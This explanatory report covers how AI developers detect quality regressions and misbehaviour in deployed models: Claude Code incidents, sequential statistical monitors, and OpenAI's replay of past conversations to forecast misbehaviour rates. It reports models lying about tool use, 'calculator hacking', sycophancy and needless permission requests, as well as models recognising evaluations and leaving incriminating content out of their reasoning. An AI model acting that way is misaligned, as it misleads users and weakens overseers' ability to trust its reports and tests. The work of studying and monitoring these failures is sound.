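Users complained so early partly because they saw individual bad answers, which evaluations average with thousands of good ones. During the 2025 routing error, about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That was nearly twice the share of requests affected in the worst hour.

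User complaints are most useful when a change is obvious and reaches everyone at once. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and OpenAI recognised the GPT-4o problem within three days. Anthropic's faults affected different groups of users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent and the company took weeks to make sense of them.

Users also raise many false alarms. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, the operator of another language-model product wrote that experienced users always say the model is getting worse, even when every available statistic shows otherwise. The operator had several times announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately praised the results. As users' tasks get harder or their programs grow more complex, they may also mistake the difference in results for a change in the model.

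The same discussion concerned an outside tracker that measured Claude Code's performance on programming tasks every day. In early 2026, before the changes that Anthropic later explained, it showed a drop of about 4% over a month. A co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, objected that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Running 50 tasks a day for a month gives about 1,500 results, enough to detect a fall of roughly 4 to 5 points, so the reported drop was near the limit of what the tracker could detect.

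Some users analysed their own records. TechRadar reported a complaint by Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, based on more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. According to the complaint, the number of times the agent gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission had risen from zero in early March to about ten a day. This is much better evidence than a general impression because it compares specific behaviour with a baseline.

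The complaint's claims about the cause were harder to verify. A member of the Claude Code team who posts as bcherny replied that a display setting removed the model's reasoning from the stored records, so an analysis could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He also defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users, but Anthropic abandoned it as the wrong choice within a few weeks. A commenter who claimed to have written the analysis said the model was thinking far less even at maximum effort. The lower default cannot explain reduced thinking at that setting, but the deletion bug may account for some of the symptoms. Anthropic denies that it ever intentionally degrades its models, and users have no access to the data that would resolve the dispute.

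Engineers usually need to see the conversation to investigate a complaint. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its engineers may do so, particularly if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback, and the company found that this made the 2025 faults harder to reproduce. A feedback command that lets users submit a session partly solves this problem without giving engineers general access to conversations. OpenAI extended the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and the team began to sort through more than 100 reports a day. This method still depends on users noticing and reporting faults, and they may be slow to report a model that flatters them.

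### Whether the 2025 remedies worked

After the 2025 incident, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of its serving software from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating user feedback without compromising users' privacy.

The first remedy was to evaluate how servers run the model, but the 2026 faults were in Claude Code. Those evaluations would not have revealed that Claude Code was requesting less effort or deleting the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers were unaffected. The new tests may have helped with this, although Anthropic doesn't credit them.

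The promised continuous testing could have covered more. If Anthropic had regularly tested the public version of Claude Code with its default settings, it might have measured the effects of lower effort and the new instruction in actual use. Detecting the deletion bug would also have required tests with long pauses. The handling of feedback remained inadequate. In 2026, as in 2025, Anthropic received complaints early but could not distinguish them from normal variation.

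The remedies of April 2026 deal with the product more directly. Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations after every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It will test changes that might reduce intelligence for a longer period, then release them gradually. It also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, which found the deletion bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. That is encouraging, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many others the reviewer would find or how often it would raise a false alarm.

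In response, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even when A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. Later it started replaying past conversations through new models before release, which can reveal problems that nobody has written a test for.

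A sycophancy test may not cover closely related behaviour. Three and a half months after the withdrawal, ChatGPT-5 showed far more harmful than helpful behaviour in the conversations about delusions that Kirgis and colleagues analysed. These results suggest that adding a test for one failure can leave others undetected. They don't show that OpenAI failed to carry out its plans, because they come from a different model and a demanding test with simulated users.

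## Sequential tests on a live stream of outcomes

A bank eventually learns which loans its model misjudged, and a support team can check a sample of its assistant's answers. These records come from real use, so they reflect changes in the users as well as the model. They give the monitoring team a stream of losses, one per case, for example 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The team must decide when losses have risen, and if it checks often enough, it will eventually see a run of high losses that is due to chance.

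### Repeated looks

A team that tests each month's cases separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the twelve tests are independent.

Testing all the cases collected so far, instead of only the latest month's, doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream of up to 1,000 values from a source that never changed. They computed an ordinary lower confidence bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, at 100 sample sizes. At any single sample size, the bound's error rate stayed within 10%. But when they recomputed the bound as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

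The usual remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. Twelve tests at 0.42% each keep the yearly rate below 5%. If the team doesn't know how many tests it will run, it can give test number i a rate of

α × 6 / (π² i²)

where α is the overall false-alarm rate. These rates add up to α however long the series continues. With α = 5%, the first test gets 3%, but the twelfth gets only 0.02%, so a change late in the year needs much stronger evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that such corrections are wasteful when each test reuses the earlier data, because they ignore the overlap.

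### A bound on the current error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct together with a stated probability. Let U be an upper bound on the system's original risk, computed once from labelled test data, and let L_t be a lower bound on its risk in use after t live cases. With τ as the largest increase the users can accept, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as

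L_t > U + τ

Each bound gets half of the permitted false-alarm rate. If the risk has not risen by more than τ, the monitor can raise an alarm only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of it ever raising a false alarm is at most α. The team can check after every case without increasing that probability.

The size of the original test limits which increases in the error rate this rule can detect. In one simulation, a baseline of 1,000 cases put U about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a measured rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm threshold would be 17.5%. A rise from 10% to 16% exceeds the tolerance, but a valid lower bound rarely exceeds the true rate, so with α = 5% the monitor has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reporting it. A larger baseline would help by lowering the threshold, which more live cases would not do.

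The tolerance keeps harmless shifts from triggering an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare their rule with conformal test martingales, an earlier method that raises an alarm when the data stop looking like independent draws from one source. In simulations with a gradually changing mix of classes, the earlier method behaved much the same whether the change was harmless or damaging. It also failed to detect a damaging shift that was already present when monitoring began, because the shifted data were consistent with one another. Their rule can detect such a shift because it compares the current error rate with the original one.

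The main simulation used a classifier built for data with two classes, one of which made up 25% of cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas varied that share from 10% to 90%, supplied up to 2,000 new cases in batches of 50, and repeated each setting 250 times. They plot the detection delays but don't list them. The monitor needed fewer cases to detect more harmful shifts, and fewer when the confidence bounds were tighter. In a second version, the share rose by 10 percentage points every 200 cases, from 25% to 85%, and the monitor consistently detected the harm.

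They also tested image classifiers on distorted pictures. On handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points, only moving the digit within the frame was consistently harmful, although a person would hardly notice the change. For photographs of objects, the model returned a set of possible labels, and the monitor checked how often the right one was missing. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently raised that rate more than 5 points above the baseline. The tests used abrupt, artificial distortions of small images, so they show that the rule can separate harmful changes from harmless ones, but not how quickly it would do so on a commercial system.

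When the live data keep changing, L_t is a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began, so it can hide a recent change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 6,000 cases to reach 17.5%, and the lower bound takes even longer to reach it.

### Testing by betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead of the average. Their monitor plays a game with imaginary money. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system's risk is above a limit ε. After each case, it multiplies its wealth by

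1 + λ(z − ε)

Here z is the loss on that case, between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor must set before the outcome is known. The wealth rises after an error and falls after a correct answer. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

If the risk is at or below ε, the average of z − ε is zero or negative, so no betting strategy makes money on average. The bet must stay below 1/ε so that the wealth never becomes negative. Suppose the monitor stops betting when its wealth first reaches 20, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. Its average wealth would be at least 20p but can't exceed the starting value of 1, so p is at most 1/20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds over the whole sequence of bets, so the team can check the wealth after every case or once a month without affecting the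 bound.

Take a limit of ε = 5% and a system whose true error rate has risen to 10%, with λ = 1.05. An error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 1.05 × 0.95 = 1.9975, so it almost exactly doubles. A correct answer multiplies it by 1 − 1.05 × 0.05 = 0.9475. Because the factors multiply, the typical growth per case is the average of their logarithms:

0.1 × ln 1.9975 + 0.9 × ln 0.9475 = 0.0207

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches ln 20 = 3.0, which takes about 3.0 / 0.0207 = 145 labelled cases. A busy service might collect that many in minutes, while a team that reviews 50 answers a month would need almost three months.

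The size of the bet strongly affects which increases in the error rate the monitor reports, and how soon. A bet of 1.05 is close to the best choice for a true error rate of 10%, but it typically loses money whenever the rate is below about 7.2%. A monitor using that bet would therefore probably never report a rise to 6%, even though 6% is over the limit. With a smaller bet of 0.21, it would report the rise, but only after about 3,000 cases.

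Nobody knows the new error rate in advance, so Timans and colleagues adjust the bet as they go:

λ = (m − ε) / (s² + (m − ε)²)

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the losses so far. They keep the result between 0 and 1/(2ε), so the monitor doesn't bet at all while the mean is below the limit. In the example, the formula settles at λ = 0.54, which is more cautious than the ideal bet and takes about 180 cases instead of 145.

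One of the lower confidence bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use comes from playing this betting game against every possible error rate at once. The bound is the lowest error rate that has not yet been ruled out.

### Quiet periods and restarts

The example assumed that the error rate was already 10% when monitoring began. Suppose instead that it is exactly 5% for the first 1,000 cases and then rises to 10%. The game is fair at 5%, so the average wealth over many imagined monitors stays at 1, but a few of them hold most of the total by chance. A typical monitor's wealth is multiplied by e^−0.0166 per case, and after 1,000 cases it is about one seventeen-millionth of its starting value. After the error rate rises, the monitor must first recover this loss, so the delay grows from 145 to about 950 cases.

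A lower error rate before the violation makes the delay longer. If the error rate was 2% for the first 1,000 cases, the delay would be about 2,030 cases. Timans and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the period before the violation and falls as the violation gets larger.

Adjusting the bet prevents most of the loss, because the monitor stops betting while the record is good. But the good record also keeps the mean low after the rate rises. If the rate is 2% for 1,000 cases and then rises to 10%, the monitor starts to bet only after 600 more cases, when the mean passes 5%. If it calculates the mean from only the last 200 cases, it starts after about 75. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if this window affects only the size of the next bet, but not if the monitor also drops old cases from its wealth.

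Practical schemes often restart the bet instead. This is like starting a new monitor at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any monitor reaches the threshold. With a fixed bet, the team only has to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A quiet period then adds almost no delay, and the delay in the example returns to at most about 145 cases.

Restarting the monitor weakens the guarantee. A single monitor with α = 5% has at least a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm, but one that keeps restarting will almost certainly raise one eventually. The average time to a false alarm is still at least 1/α cases, according to a 1971 result that Podkopaev and Ramdas cite. With α = 5%, that is only 20 cases, so the threshold has to be much higher.

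A higher threshold adds little delay, because wealth grows exponentially once the error rate is too high. A service with 1,000 labelled cases a day needs a threshold of 365,000 to average at least a year between false alarms. At that threshold, the delay in the example rises to about 620 cases, less than a day's worth. A team with few labelled cases could instead restart a standard monitor every quarter. Its chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% per quarter and, if the quarters are independent, at most 19% per year.

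### Detection delays in three experiments

Timans and colleagues tested the betting method with a risk limit of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In one experiment, a classifier for photographs of animals and vehicles had to recognise pictures of house numbers as outliers, and the share of these pictures rose by 5 percentage points every 200 images. In another, a model trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to identify buildings and land use in images from the next five years. A third used about 12,000 readings from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out.

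The table gives the average number of labelled cases between when the risk exceeded the limit and the alarm. It compares betting with a simple rule that raises an alarm when the average loss exceeds the limit. Each method used either all cases so far or only the last 50.

| Change | Average loss, all cases | Average loss, last 50 | Betting, all cases | Betting, last 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More outlier images | 408 | 77 | 563 | 349 |
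| Later satellite images | 166 | 101 | 262 | 239 |
| Turbine wear | 1,373 | 146 | 1,416 | 394 |

The window helped most with the turbine, which had a long healthy period before the decline. It cut the betting method's delay from 1,416 to 394 cases.

The simple rule was faster in every row of the table, but it was unreliable with the 50-case window. Each experiment monitored many settings of the model's decision threshold. The simple rule's false-alarm rate exceeded 10% for 71% of the settings in the outlier experiment, 6% in the satellite image experiment and 9% in the turbine experiment. The betting method raised no false alarms in any setting in the table. The averages also make the simple rule look somewhat faster than it is, because an alarm before the violation counts as a negative delay.

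Individual results varied widely around these averages. For the turbine with a 50-case window, the standard deviation was 514 cases, more than the average. When outliers suddenly replaced all the normal images, the alarm came after about 90 images, and much of that delay was probably due to a rule that the monitor must collect 100 images before it can raise an alarm.

Batches can also make a delay look shorter than it is. With ten images per step and a window of 50 steps, the delay in the outlier experiment fell from 349 steps to 176. Those 176 steps contain 1,760 images, so the alarm came sooner but needed five times as many labels.

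The false-alarm guarantee applies to each monitor separately, however long it runs. A team that monitors 20 independent kinds of failure at 5% each has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing α by 20 keeps that overall chance to at most 5%, but it raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 400 and doubles the delay in the worked example to about 290 cases.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

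The main objection to these methods is that they require knowing whether each answer was right, which can take a long time to find out. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes the payment, and that a loan may default months after the bank approves it.

If all outcomes arrive eventually, the tests still work, but the waiting time adds to the detection delay. With loans, the first outcomes to arrive can also make the model look worse than it is, because a loan can default within months but may take years to repay in full. Comparing groups of loans after the same waiting time avoids this.

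When people can judge an answer immediately, the team can label a random sample. The betting test uses only labelled cases, so in the example it needs about 145 whether the system handles a thousand requests a month or a million. The sample has to be random, so the team can't rely on user complaints, which contain far more errors than ordinary requests.

Some methods need no new labels, but they rely on assumptions about what has changed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) covers label shift, in which only the frequencies of the classes change. Under that assumption, a monitor can detect the change from the inputs alone. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such assumptions are often unrealistic. In an epidemic, for example, a disease becomes more common, but its symptoms may also change as the virus mutates.

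In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule by replacing the true errors with predicted ones. They train a second model, the error estimator, on labelled data to predict from the input how large the main model's error will be. They then choose a cut-off above which a case counts as probably bad, and monitor the share of live cases above it. The method raises an alarm when that share clearly exceeds the original share of bad cases plus a tolerance.

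This can work even with a poor estimator, because the estimator only has to separate bad cases from good ones, not predict the exact error. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health. They removed some kinds of cases from the training data so that the main model would handle them badly, then gradually brought them back. The estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors but still flagged between 40% and 90% of the bad cases, and usually no more than a quarter of their flags were wrong.

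The cases the estimator misses make the monitor slower to detect an increase in bad cases. If the estimator flags 70% of bad cases, a 10-point rise in bad cases raises the flagged share by only 7 points.

The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that good cases the estimator wrongly flags make up no larger a share of the live data than of the original data. Amoukou and colleagues find only small violations of this assumption in their experiments. If users began to send requests that look difficult but are easy for the model, the assumption could fail, causing false alarms.

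Concept drift is probably more dangerous. If the right answers change while the inputs look the same, the estimator predicts the same errors as before, so the true error rate could double without an alarm. The guarantee only limits false alarms, so it doesn't cover missed changes like this one.

### Reproducing a shift on labelled data

Leest and colleagues take another approach, which they call online model testing. They take older data with known outcomes, apply the changes seen in the live data, and measure how well the model performs on the altered data. This requires knowing what caused the changes.

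Their main example is a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will let their subscriptions lapse. Suppose recorded listening falls. Customers may be losing interest, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software that links customers to their listening records may have failed for some of them and filled the gaps with zeros. The model receives the same numbers either way, but in the second case customers are no more likely to leave than before.

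Existing methods each assume one of these explanations. Importance weighting assumes that the population has changed, and gives more weight to old customers who resemble the current ones. Optimal transport, as used here, assumes that only the recorded values have changed, so it matches current records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes. Leest and colleagues simulated both kinds of change and measured how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that happened with the share of actual departures that the model predicted.

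| What changed | No adjustment | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but was worse than no adjustment when the assumption was wrong. When both changes happened together, the team would have done better to assume that nothing had changed.

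Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce the two kinds of change separately. They use the system's logs to identify faults in the data, such as failed links between two tables, and to measure how often they occur. They then introduce the same faults into the old data at the same rate. Next, they reweight the old customers to match the current population, using only the information that the faults have not affected. Finally, they run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known outcomes.

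Repeating the test with one fault removed shows how much the model would improve if engineers repaired that fault. An alarm based on the error rate alone can't provide this counterfactual information.

In the experiments, the combined method usually gave the best estimates of current performance. With missing data in the streaming case, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 percentage points without adjustment, 4.9 with importance weighting and 3.0 with the combined method. Across twelve other datasets, the combined method reduced the average error from 3.4 points without adjustment to 1.7. For loan defaults with missing data, however, the unadjusted F1 score was slightly more accurate.

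Leest and colleagues also followed the streaming model through twelve simulated weeks with five faults. In week 6, the link to the customer profiles failed for many customers, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a change in how the system recorded payment types would have helped most. Engineers who ranked faults by the number of records affected would have chosen the wrong one to fix. In week 12, updating the outdated listening data would have lowered the F1 score.

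The method missed the most serious decline, in week 8, when the model's performance fell sharply but the estimate did not. The share of customers leaving had almost doubled from the week before, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish. Reweighting earlier customers can account for a change in the mix of customers, but it can't detect that customers of the same description have become more likely to leave. Amoukou and colleagues' error estimator has the same limitation.

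The experiments also favoured the method in some ways. The faults were artificial, and in the main tests the method was given information about all of them. With four faults at once, its estimates got worse as more of them were left unidentified. All the data were tables of customer or case records, so the results don't show whether the approach would work for a language model, where a change in the requests is much harder to describe.

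The estimates have no guaranteed false-alarm rate either. In the twelve-week case, the system tested for five possible faults every week at a significance level of 10%. If nothing had been wrong, those 60 tests would have produced up to six false positives on average. This matters less than it would for an alarm, because reproducing a fault that doesn't exist barely changes the old data.

The true outcomes would have shown the decline in week 8, but each became available only 37 days after the prediction. A streaming company can't shorten that wait by hiring reviewers, because nobody can label a decision the customer hasn't made yet. In the meantime, it can use the estimates to set priorities, and it can run a sequential test on the outcomes as they arrive to catch what the estimates missed. The operator of a language-model assistant often has a shorter wait, because a reviewer can judge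 many of the assistant's answers the same day.

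## Replaying past conversations through a new model before release

Sequential tests can detect a harmful update only after users have received bad answers from it. A developer can get an earlier warning by giving the new model conversations that users had with the old one. OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

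### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The candidate model writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.
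4. Another language model, the grader, checks each reply for a fixed list of misbehaviours. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of real replies with the same instructions, and the team compares the two rates.

The candidate model answers requests that users sent to the old model. This is like rerunning an old test suite, except that the requests are recent and nobody chose them for their difficulty. The comparison after release is itself a rolling evaluation.

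Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

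The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. One kept every rate the same as the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI relies on these prompts in release decisions, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories.

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real rates. The main results use these later forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

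### Predicting the direction of change

A company deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know which misbehaviours will become more common. Among the categories that the challenging prompts cover, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in only 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%). When the team included the other categories, the simulation was right in 84% of cases.

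Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concerned extremism. Every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on those prompts, so the test predicted no change. In five of the 13 cases, the simulation was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, all five differences would favour the same method about 6% of the time. That calculation treats the cases as independent, but three of the five concern the same category, so 6% is probably too low.

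A company can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, so it has to rely on the size of the predicted change. In the nine categories that both methods cover, Williams and colleagues' rounded rates include 12 predicted changes of at least that size, and ten were in the right direction. For the 14 real changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction eight times and the challenging prompts nine times, which is little better than guessing.

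### Predicting the rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
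|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which would have been hard to guess from the previous model. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

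Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming that rates would not change. The registered score was the negative log-likelihood, which is high when a forecast makes the observed count improbable. The simulation scored better in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the test did not support the hypothesis that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). By error factor, it beat the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

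Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and real rates for the three models. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some misbehaviours are always a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions, and using GPT-5.2's old rates as the predictions gives 0.87.

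The simulation predicted rates better than the challenging prompts did (p = 0.047), but the team doesn't regard this as confirmation because it had to correct an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts it registered before the release, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and concluded that the audit would have revealed the problem beforehand. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across the four models. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, so this one retrospective success doesn't show how well the audit would find a rarer problem.

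Calculator hacking also produced the largest error for GPT-5.4, whose real rate was 21 times the forecast. To find out why, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers those from its own users, and r(5.4) its real rate. Then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

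The left-hand bracket is the error from using old conversations. In the right-hand bracket, the model and the conversations are the same, so apart from chance, any difference comes from the simulation. For the worst forecasts, most of the error came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference, since corrected by OpenAI, between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. Anthropic's staff had a similar problem when they tested a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one. A developer can look for such errors without waiting for a release by replaying the current model's conversations through the same model and comparing the result with its known rates.

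### Simulated tools

Replaying a chat is much easier than replaying the work of an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network. The files and websites may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses.

The team tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the programming agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the test, GPT-5.5 repeated the last step while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make the simulated responses realistic, GPT-5.4 had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services.

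Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions of each last step and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of the information, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

A convincing simulation could still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, so replaying a model's own work is the more useful check. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its misbehaviour rates were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. The method is weakest when the new model works very differently from the old one, because the original conversation gives the simulator little guidance. All the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff and had complete records of the code, so outside customers' tasks may be harder to reproduce.

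### Whether the model knows it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make any staged test misleading. Replayed conversations come from real users, so they should contain fewer signs of a test.

Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also used a monitor to search the model's private reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, a staged situation that checks whether a model will deceive or break rules. They used another monitor to detect metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the situation the model has been given, such as who might be checking its answer.

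| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8%* |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

*Alignment tests only.

The gap is very large, but the traditional tests in this comparison, which included mathematics competition questions and programming benchmarks, were easy to recognise. The copy of the model often relied on obvious clues such as an exam-style question. The comparison left out the challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations and might have done nearly as well as the replays.

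The model called real and replayed conversations real about equally often, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that a model could never tell them apart. Nobody asked the model to distinguish a replay from the original, which would have been a stricter test.

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can change over time, which makes this year's test results harder to compare with last year's. OpenAI found that during one stage of training o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model reasoned about being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although that stage included no alignment training. If this awareness makes a model behave better during tests, its score on an unchanged annual test suite can rise even if its behavior in ordinary use has not improved.

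A low rate of mentions of being tested is also less informative if a model can leave relevant information out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The news outlet Transformer reports that Astra nevertheless mentioned being in an evaluation much more often than Sol. A fall in such mentions would be hard to interpret, because the model might have stopped recognising tests or only stopped writing about them.

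### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can replay public conversations in place of ChatGPT's private ones, which they can't access. One public collection, WildChat, contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

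Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the analysis with two more models and found that 95% of WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, but for six misbehaviours connected with tools or longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

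Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 3.1 without the reasoning and 2.5 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reasoning matters much more for some misbehaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that removing it roughly tripled the error for replies that concealed the model's uncertainty.

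An outside evaluator could therefore use public conversations to see which common faults have become more frequent between two versions, but not to certify that a fault's rate is below a limit. It is also unclear whether the method works as well for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models and only OpenAI has compared the results with its private data.

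Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking by Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, and the two rankings ordered 53 of 55 pairs the same way. Because Petri stages unusual, high-stakes situations, Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults such as weak handling of uncertainty. They also warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

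Companies that build products on a served model are in a better position than independent evaluators because they have their users' conversations. If their privacy rules allow it, they could replay these conversations through a successor model during the notice period before the old model shuts down.

### Users and conversations outside the sample

Replaying past conversations relies on the assumption that the new model's users will behave like the old model's. In the GPT-5 series, this assumption caused only moderate errors, but successive models in that series did broadly similar things. A new tool or a major improvement could attract requests that don't appear in any old conversation.

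Williams and colleagues found that, in a typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. They compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts only with conversations from the second and third weeks after release, so the results don't show whether a forecast would hold six months later. Replaying conversations once before release therefore does not replace testing afterwards.

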